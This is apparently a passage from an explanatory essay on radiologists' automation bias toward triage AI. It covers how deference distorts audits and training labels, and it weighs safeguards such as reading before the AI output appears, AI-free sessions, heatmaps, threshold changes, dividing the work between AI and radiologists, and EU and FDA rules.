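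The AI did not cause all of the 5.7 extra misses per radiologist. About two came from changes that went against the AI's output. Some of the rest could be due to looking at the X-rays a second time, since everyone read them without AI first. The result also depends on what is counted. With the AI, the radiologists missed more individual fractures but fewer X-rays with at least one fracture (14.6 instead of 20.1).

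A radiologist who copies the AI only when she is unsure may lose less than the formula predicts. Suppose she is unsure about 300 of the 1,000 abnormal films and would get half of them right, while she gets 650 of the other 700 right. If the AI does equally well on both groups and she copies it on 150 of the unsure films, her sensitivity rises to 86% and she still catches 72 or 73 of the AI's misses. If she instead copied it on 150 films chosen at random, her sensitivity would be 81.5% and she would catch 68 misses. Deference ought to work this selectively, but it stops working when the films that make her unsure are also hard for the AI, as in the faint-film example, because she then copies the AI where it is least reliable.

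### Audits that use the signed report as the answer

Hospitals need to know whether their AI still works, and the cheapest way to find out is to compare its flags with the signed reports. If the radiologist has copied some of those flags, the audit partly compares the AI with itself. The share of flags that appear to be confirmed is

apparent share = (1 − c) × 42.5% + c

where 42.5% is the share that the department's radiologist would confirm if she read independently. Half of the flags are in fact correct throughout.

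| Copying share (c) | Flags that appear confirmed | Flags actually correct | Reported abnormal films that the AI had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 50% | 61.2% |
| 0.15 | 51.1% | 50% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 71.3% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The last column shows the AI's apparent sensitivity, and its true sensitivity is 90%. When the radiologist reads independently, the audit understates the AI's performance because it counts her 405 false alarms on unflagged films as abnormalities the AI missed. When she copies about 13% of the time, the audit's figure for confirmed flags happens to be correct, at 50%. Beyond that, the audit overstates the AI's performance more with every film she copies.

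Such an audit can also hide a fault. Suppose a software update doubles the number of false flags from 900 to 1,800, so that only a third of all flags are now correct. An independent radiologist would confirm 30% of them, down from 42.5% before the update, and the department would investigate. A radiologist who has come to copy half of the AI's results would confirm 65%. If the department compared this with its first-year figure of 42.5%, it would conclude that the AI had improved. Monthly checks would show a drop from 71.3%, but only half the drop seen with an independent reader.

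The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, runs a national registry called Assess-AI on this principle. *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* announced it in November 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit their AI results and radiology reports, a language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often the two agree. It then compares each hospital with similar hospitals and with national benchmarks.

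ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred them from the reports and no radiologist annotated the images. That caveat accounts for errors in reading the report, but not for the chance that the AI under audit influenced what the radiologist wrote. A hospital whose radiologists defer heavily to the AI could therefore score better than one with the same software and more independent radiologists. If radiologists drifted everywhere, the national benchmark would rise too and no hospital would stand out. The registry can still detect a sudden failure, such as a program that stops flagging bleeds after a scanner upgrade, as long as radiologists still find some of the bleeds themselves.

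### Reports as training data

The problem gets worse if a vendor trains the next version of the AI on the same reports. At c = 0, the signed reports correct 935 of the AI's 1,000 errors, and a new version could learn from those corrections. At c = 0.5 they correct about 468, and at c = 1 they correct none.

The total number of wrong labels grows more slowly, from 650 at c = 0 to 825 at c = 0.5, so a spot check of label quality might raise little concern. But the share of wrong labels that repeat an error of the AI rises from one in ten to nearly two-thirds. Training on many films can average out randomly scattered errors, but when the labels repeat the AI's own errors, the new version learns to keep making them.

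Clinicians can also influence an AI by answering before it does. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when the model answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A triage program always answers first, so radiologists mainly influence it through the labels used to train it.

A crossover experiment shows how much the choice of labels can matter even without retraining. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. Each student did the task once with an AI and once without, four weeks apart, and about half had the AI first. The researchers had trained the AI on labels from the public collection that supplied the X-rays. They scored the students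 against those labels and then against the readings of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who had not seen the original labels or the AI output.

The AI raised the students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The panel considered 23 of the 50 knees too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy by the panel's standard rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain came from the 23 borderline knees, where seeing the AI output moved 116 answers to the collection's label and 26 away from it.

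Two knees in the study resemble the shared misses in the invented department. The collection's labels and the AI's readings were both normal, but the panel found arthritis. Students agreed with the AI on these knees 51 times, which counts as correctly trusting the AI under the collection's labels but as over-reliance under the panel's. The scoring reverses for three other knees, where the AI and the panel both found arthritis but the collection's labels showed none.

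Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI matched the collection's labels especially often on the knees the panel disputed. They also can't say which set of labels is closer to the truth, since the panel's members agreed only slightly on the exact grade. The experiment does not demonstrate a feedback loop, because the students were not radiologists and nobody retrained the AI on their answers. But it does show that the same decisions can support different conclusions about an AI, depending on whose labels they are scored against, which is reason enough not to score them against AI-influenced reports.

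### When the AI is the better reader

If the AI is more accurate than the radiologist, it is hard to object to her agreeing with it more. If the AI finds 98% of abnormal films and she finds 80%, adopting all of its results would lead her to catch 196 films she would have missed and miss 16 she would have caught, per 1,000 abnormal films. In a department where her report is final, insisting on her independence for its own sake would harm far more patients than it protected.

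The theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also implies that if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the best decisions eventually come from the AI alone. When the human and the AI rely on largely the same information, the human should decide alone at first and the AI should decide alone later, with no stage in between at which an AI-assisted human is the best choice. On this view, a department whose radiologist copies nearly all of the AI's readings is paying for a second reading without getting one. If the AI is accurate enough, the radiologist's time would be better spent on other work.

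It is hard to know whether the AI is better, and at what. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 17 Singapore radiologists on 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The AI's area under the curve was 0.93 and the four consultants' was 0.90, a difference that could be due to chance. The consultants disagreed with the AI in 319 of their 2,000 readings. The AI was right in 174 of these and the consultants in 145. These counts match the accuracy figures for the assisted readings, so the disagreements seem to have remained after the consultants saw the AI's output.

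If the consultants had always deferred to the AI, their sensitivity would have risen from 70.5% to 79.6% and their specificity would have fallen from 97.0% to 90.8%. Their accuracy on this test set would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points. In a screening population where 1% of women have cancer, consultants who always deferred would find about nine more cancers and raise about 610 more false alarms per 10,000 women, and their overall accuracy would drop from 96.7% to 90.7%. Whether the AI is more accurate therefore depends on how common disease is and where the hospital sets the threshold. The case for deferring is stronger for junior trainees, who were right in only 278 of their 838 disagreements with the AI.

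Radiologists are clearly better than the AI at some tasks. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists who could see the AI output missed 12 brain bleeds on head CT and raised four false alarms, while the AI programs missed 45 and raised 293. These radiologists were evidently not copying the AI much, and patients would have been much worse off if they had.

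*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that even a better AI can miss some of what a weaker reader finds. In the lung nodule comparison, the radiologists found 68 nodules that the AI missed. If radiologists converge on the AI's readings, nobody checks for such abnormalities.

A colleague's opinion may not restore the check if the colleague uses the same AI. In the fracture study by Pauling and colleagues, agreement among the radiologists on individual fractures rose from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.66 once they all had the AI's marks. In the invented department, two radiologists with unrelated errors would both miss the same 40 of the 1,000 abnormal films. That number rises to 45 if each copies the AI on half of her films, although each is now more sensitive, and to 100 if both copy it on every film.

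Drift poses the greatest risk on films with an abnormality that the AI was not built to detect. In the Singapore workflow, a film with only a bone lesion goes to the bottom of the list, however accurate the program is on its ten findings. A radiologist who has learned from thousands of films that the program is usually right about lungs may also take the lack of a flag as a sign that the bones are normal.

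## Ways to protect the human reading, and their costs

A radiologist who reads the whole film before seeing the AI output can't take a missing flag as a sign that the bones are normal. NHS trainers already teach staff to work in this order, and it requires little more than software that hides the result. But a radiologist can still abandon a correct opinion when the AI disagrees.

### Reading before the AI output appears

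In the dog X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who read the X-rays before seeing the AI's flags then reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. Most of the difference came from findings that did not need immediate care (65% against 76%). For critical findings, the rates were 65% and 67%. If chest radiologists behave the same way, reading first will change their reporting of pneumothorax less than their reporting of minor findings.

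Radiologists who read the X-ray before seeing the AI's output were slightly more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, but slightly less accurate when it was right. On the findings with the most reliable answers, their accuracy was 66% against 62% where the AI was wrong, and 94% against 96% where it was right. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so the loss occurred far more often than the gain, and overall accuracy was 90% for those who read first and 91% for the others. Those who read first also found the AI less useful.

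AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 simulation in which radiologists got almost no protection from recording their own opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. Filippo Pesapane's team had six colleagues read 200 mammograms with an AI's suggested suspicion categories, and secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion first followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they recorded their own opinion first, they changed a correct opinion to match the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

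The veterinary radiologists changed only 5% of their answers that disagreed with the AI. To change an answer, they had to reverse a yes or a no, whereas the breast radiologists could move one step along a scale, which may have felt like a smaller concession. A department can't assume that its radiologists will hold to their first readings.

It is uncertain whether reading the image before seeing the AI's output takes longer. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they read first. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection on CT, pooled three studies in which readers saw the AI marks only after their own reading. Reading this way took 77.5 seconds longer per scan than reading without AI, but the confidence interval runs from 57.5 seconds faster to 212.6 seconds slower.

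A triage system undermines the practice of reading a film before seeing the AI's result, because the order of the list reveals part of that result. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) raises this problem for trainees, who lose the chance of a blinded first look when the AI moves a film to the top.

### Sessions without the AI, and plans for downtime

Regular AI-free sessions are meant to keep radiologists in practice at finding abnormalities themselves. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether this works. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some examinations without AI, but unaided detection fell in Poland and held steady or improved in Japan.

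Patients whose scans are read in AI-free sessions lose the benefit of the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers found 88% of aneurysms without AI and 97% with it. If one session in ten were AI-free and the same figures held, the department would miss about one more aneurysm in every 100. The loss would be much greater among inexperienced readers, who found 69% alone and 100% with AI, than among very experienced ones, who found 94% and 97%. AI-free sessions would therefore put trainees' patients at the most risk, even though trainees have the most to gain from the practice.

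A department can avoid most of this loss by showing radiologists the AI output after they record a reading, as it would with the AI-withheld films used to measure drift. It could also use old films for the sessions, but this takes radiologists away from current work.

AI-free sessions also prepare a department for software outages. The aneurysm readers averaged 179 seconds per scan without AI and 136 with it. A department staffed for the faster pace would need about a third more reading time during an outage, or would get through only three-quarters of its list. Its outage plan should therefore name the extra readers and the films that can wait.

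The plan also needs a rule for ordering the queue, since the triage order disappears along with the flags. For example, requests from the emergency department could go first. The screen should show that the AI has not run. Warning radiologists at the start of the outage to search more carefully would take almost no effort.

### Feedback on the AI's errors

Radiologists notice the AI's obvious false alarms but seldom learn what it missed. Feedback from later scans and confirmed diagnoses could correct this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. Practice on only ten cases seems to have made the medical trainees in the lung CT workshop trust the AI more selectively.

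In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends a less laborious version, in which the radiologist writes one line every time she overrules the AI or changes her reading to match it. He argues that after a year the log will show where the tool fails in that department. A radiologist in the hypothetical department who reads 31 films a day would write nearly five lines a day at first.

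A log of disagreements between the radiologist and the AI leaves out findings that both missed. Identifying those requires a cancer registry or a review of earlier X-rays when a disease comes to light, which may be months or years later. The log also gets shorter as the radiologist defers more to the AI, which could be mistaken for progress.

Feedback to radiologists should include the AI's correct flags as well as its misses, along with its error rate for each finding. A radiologist who sees 20 of the AI's misses and none of its correct flags may stop trusting it altogether, and then miss abnormalities it would have flagged. Much of the advice in this area has not yet been tested. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), which covers AI in breast imaging, marks some of the biases it discusses as theoretical and notes that direct evidence from breast imaging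 is limited.

### Changing the threshold

A department can also set the AI's threshold to reduce the type of error that its radiologists are worst at correcting. In their eye-tracking study, Taib and colleagues found that breast readers did much worse on cancers that the AI had missed, and concluded that hospitals should account for this when setting thresholds.

Suppose the hypothetical department lowers the AI's flagging threshold to reduce misses, which raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lowers specificity from 90% to 80%. The radiologist still copies the AI on 15% of films.

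| Per 10,000 films | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films the AI misses | 100 | 50 |
| False flags | 900 | 1,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 35% |
| Abnormal films among the unflagged | 1 in 82 | 1 in 145 |
| Joint misses | 32 | 16 |
| Radiologist's false alarms | 518 | 653 |

Joint misses fall by half, but 135 more people with normal films get a false alarm. That may be worthwhile for pneumothorax, since a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm often means only another image. But a false alarm for a faint nodule can lead to CT scans and months of worry.

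The calculation assumes that the radiologist's behaviour stays the same, but it might change. A smaller share of the unflagged films would be abnormal, so she would have more reason to hurry through them. Her catch rate on the AI's misses would have to fall from 68% to 36% to cancel the gain. She may also begin to ignore flags when only about a third of them are right. The top of the queue would hold 2,750 films instead of 1,800, so an urgent patient would wait behind more people who have nothing wrong.

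### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap can in principle help a radiologist reject a flag that came from a nipple shadow or an ECG lead. In the mammography simulation, the six radiologists read the cases again with heatmaps at least a month later. AuntMinnieEurope reported that the share of cases in which they followed a wrong suggestion that was shown first fell from 36.1% to 17.8%, and the share in which they abandoned a correct first opinion fell from 33.9% to 17.2%.

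The least experienced radiologists improved most. They had followed wrong suggestions in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and this fell to 12 of 60 (20.0%). This group had only two radiologists, so one person's habits could account for much of the change. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one case in six.

The heatmap session also came last, after everyone had read the same mammograms without AI and then with it. By then the radiologists may have noticed that the AI was often wrong. In a statistical model, the odds of following a wrong suggestion with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them. This would lower a rate of 36.1% only to about 24%, so under this model other factors appear to explain part of the raw fall. The researchers caution that an AI wrong in 30% of cases is far worse than one a hospital would use, and they present the result as showing that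 such bias can change.

An earlier and larger trial found no clear evidence that explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without image explanations. The participants used the history, test results and a chest X-ray to judge what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased AI reduced this by 11.3 percentage points, and the same AI with explanations reduced it by 9.1.

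The difference of 2.3 points has a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't rule out that explanations recover more than half of the loss. But the explanations should have made the errors easy to see, because some showed the AI relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). Breast radiologists, who interpret images all day, may be better at recognising that a highlighted area is harmless.

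Other studies have also had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found 13 studies that tested how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests why explanations can backfire. In an experiment it cites, people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without evaluating its content. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper favours prompts that require a response, such as asking the user why the recommendation might be wrong. These prompts take time on every case, including the many where the AI is right.

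Heatmaps can also be inaccurate. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a study of chest X-rays in which some methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 at locating disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Heatmaps help little when the AI overlooks a nodule, because there is no flag to explain. They therefore work better against false alarms that radiologists copy from the AI than against findings that both miss. Devices in the US triage class can't show heatmaps because they aren't allowed to mark the image.

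### Limits on reading pace

Rosbach and colleagues reported that pathology experts gave more weight to an AI's estimate under time pressure. Time pressure in clinical work is also likely to worsen errors from automation bias, according to an editorial on Jabbour's trial. A department could respond by capping the number of films per session, or by keeping the target the same when the AI makes reading faster.

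A department that keeps its old reading quota gives up much of what the hospital bought the AI for. At the speeds in the aneurysm study, readers with AI could read about 32% more scans in the same time. If the department has a long backlog, waiting for a reading may cause patients more harm than the extra care prevents.

More time also doesn't guarantee a better search. The three chest radiologists tested by Matsumoto and colleagues spent longer on films with correct boxes, which the researchers describe as finding quickly and then verifying thoroughly. Extra time on a marked nodule doesn't help a radiologist find an unmarked one. A pace limit would probably help most on unflagged films, and a department could check reading times on those films before imposing a limit everywhere. Radiologists are unlikely to notice changes in their own reading. Pesapane contrasts automation bias with fatigue,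 which people can feel.

### Dividing the work differently

All these measures rely on one radiologist to both use the AI and check it. A hospital could instead give the two jobs to different people, or have the AI and the radiologist work independently.

The smallest change is to have a second radiologist read a sample of films without seeing the AI output or the first report. Suppose this reader takes 500 of the invented department's unflagged films. About six would show an abnormality that the AI missed. The first radiologist, who copies the AI on 15% of films, would have missed about two of the six, and the second would find one or two of those if the two radiologists' errors are unrelated. That is a small gain for 500 extra readings. The second readings are more useful for measuring drift, because they are independent of the AI and the first report.

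Radiologists could also read each X-ray and dictate the report without seeing the AI's flags. A program would then check the report and raise an alert only where the AI found something that the report omits. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes this as quality control that leaves routine cases undisturbed.

However, the alerts would be less reliable than ordinary flags. If the invented radiologist reads independently, she omits 180 true flags and 855 false ones from her reports, so only about one alert in six would be right. She might soon dismiss the alerts automatically. The check also comes too late to speed up an urgent film, unless the hospital keeps using the AI to sort the queue and accepts that the order hints at the AI's flags.

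Two other arrangements come from breast screening. In the first, AI checks mammograms that two people have already called normal and sends suspicious ones to an arbitrator. In a prospective study that the review cites, this found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. In the second, the AI serves as second reader whenever it agrees with the first, and a second person reads only the disagreements. In a simulation, this removed up to 87% of second human readings. The second arrangement depends heavily on the first reader's independence, because if she and the AI both miss a cancer, no second person reads the mammogram.

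The saving is smaller when the AI replaces one of two readers and people arbitrate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that this arrangement would reduce total reading time by 32.1% and increase arbitration readings by 60.3%. It also estimated a higher cancer detection rate, although the arrangement missed 40 cancers that two human readers had caught. The higher rate may not hold in practice, because panels in the London arbitration study dismissed most of the extra cancers that the AI had flagged. The saving would not apply to chest X-rays, which usually have only one human reader.

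Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue in a *Radiology* editorial for dividing the work more clearly, so that AI and radiologists overlap less. Rajpurkar told the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". The editorial proposes that AI and radiologists handle different stages in turn, or that hospitals assign each case to AI, a radiologist or both according to its complexity. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that the two favour the second option, which could include letting the AI rule out normal films.

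Letting the AI report some films alone prevents drift on those films, because the radiologist never reads them. She would also see a higher share of abnormal films, which might keep her more alert. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 films are abnormal, and the AI reports the 3,000 it is most confident about, three of which are abnormal. The other 7,000 would include 997 abnormal films, raising the share she sees from 10% to 14%.

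Critics object to removing the last human check. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that a radiologist's final supervision is essential for patient safety and legal responsibility, and that experts should decide every borderline case. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar himself said "We're not there yet" about AI systems that can handle the breadth of a senior resident's work. He suggested that independent bodies might certify such systems.

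Auditing them would take a lot of human reading. If the department checked 300 of the 3,000 films and found no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, or 30 abnormal films. To be 95% confident that it was below one in 1,000, experts would have to read about 3,000 films without finding a miss. They could accumulate these over several months, but the audit would use up some of the labour saved.

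Drift also makes handing films to the AI look safer than it is. If the AI alone reported every unflagged film, the invented department would lose 80 catches if its radiologist had been reading independently, but only 40 if she had been copying the AI on half of her films. A trial conducted after years of AI use could therefore make the human reading seem to add little, when it had added twice as much at the start. A fair trial would compare the AI's reports with independent readings.

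### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices, to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Once they do, a hospital may try to meet the last one with training and warnings, since the article does not require anyone to measure whether readers have come to defer more to the AI. Awareness protects readers only weakly, because people seldom notice this bias in themselves.

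In the United States, the FDA's specific controls for triage software do not require hospitals to track how radiologists' readings change. General device rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but if the software and the radiologist both miss a finding, the miss could easily look like an ordinary error by the radiologist who signed the report.

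Professional bodies recognise the problem but do not require anyone to measure it. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warned in 2024 that automation bias can weaken a reader's ability to oversee an AI, and called for more research on how people and AI interact. Hospitals that submit data to the American College of Radiology's voluntary registry could add readings made with the AI's flags hidden, which would show how much of a rise in agreement with the AI persists without them.
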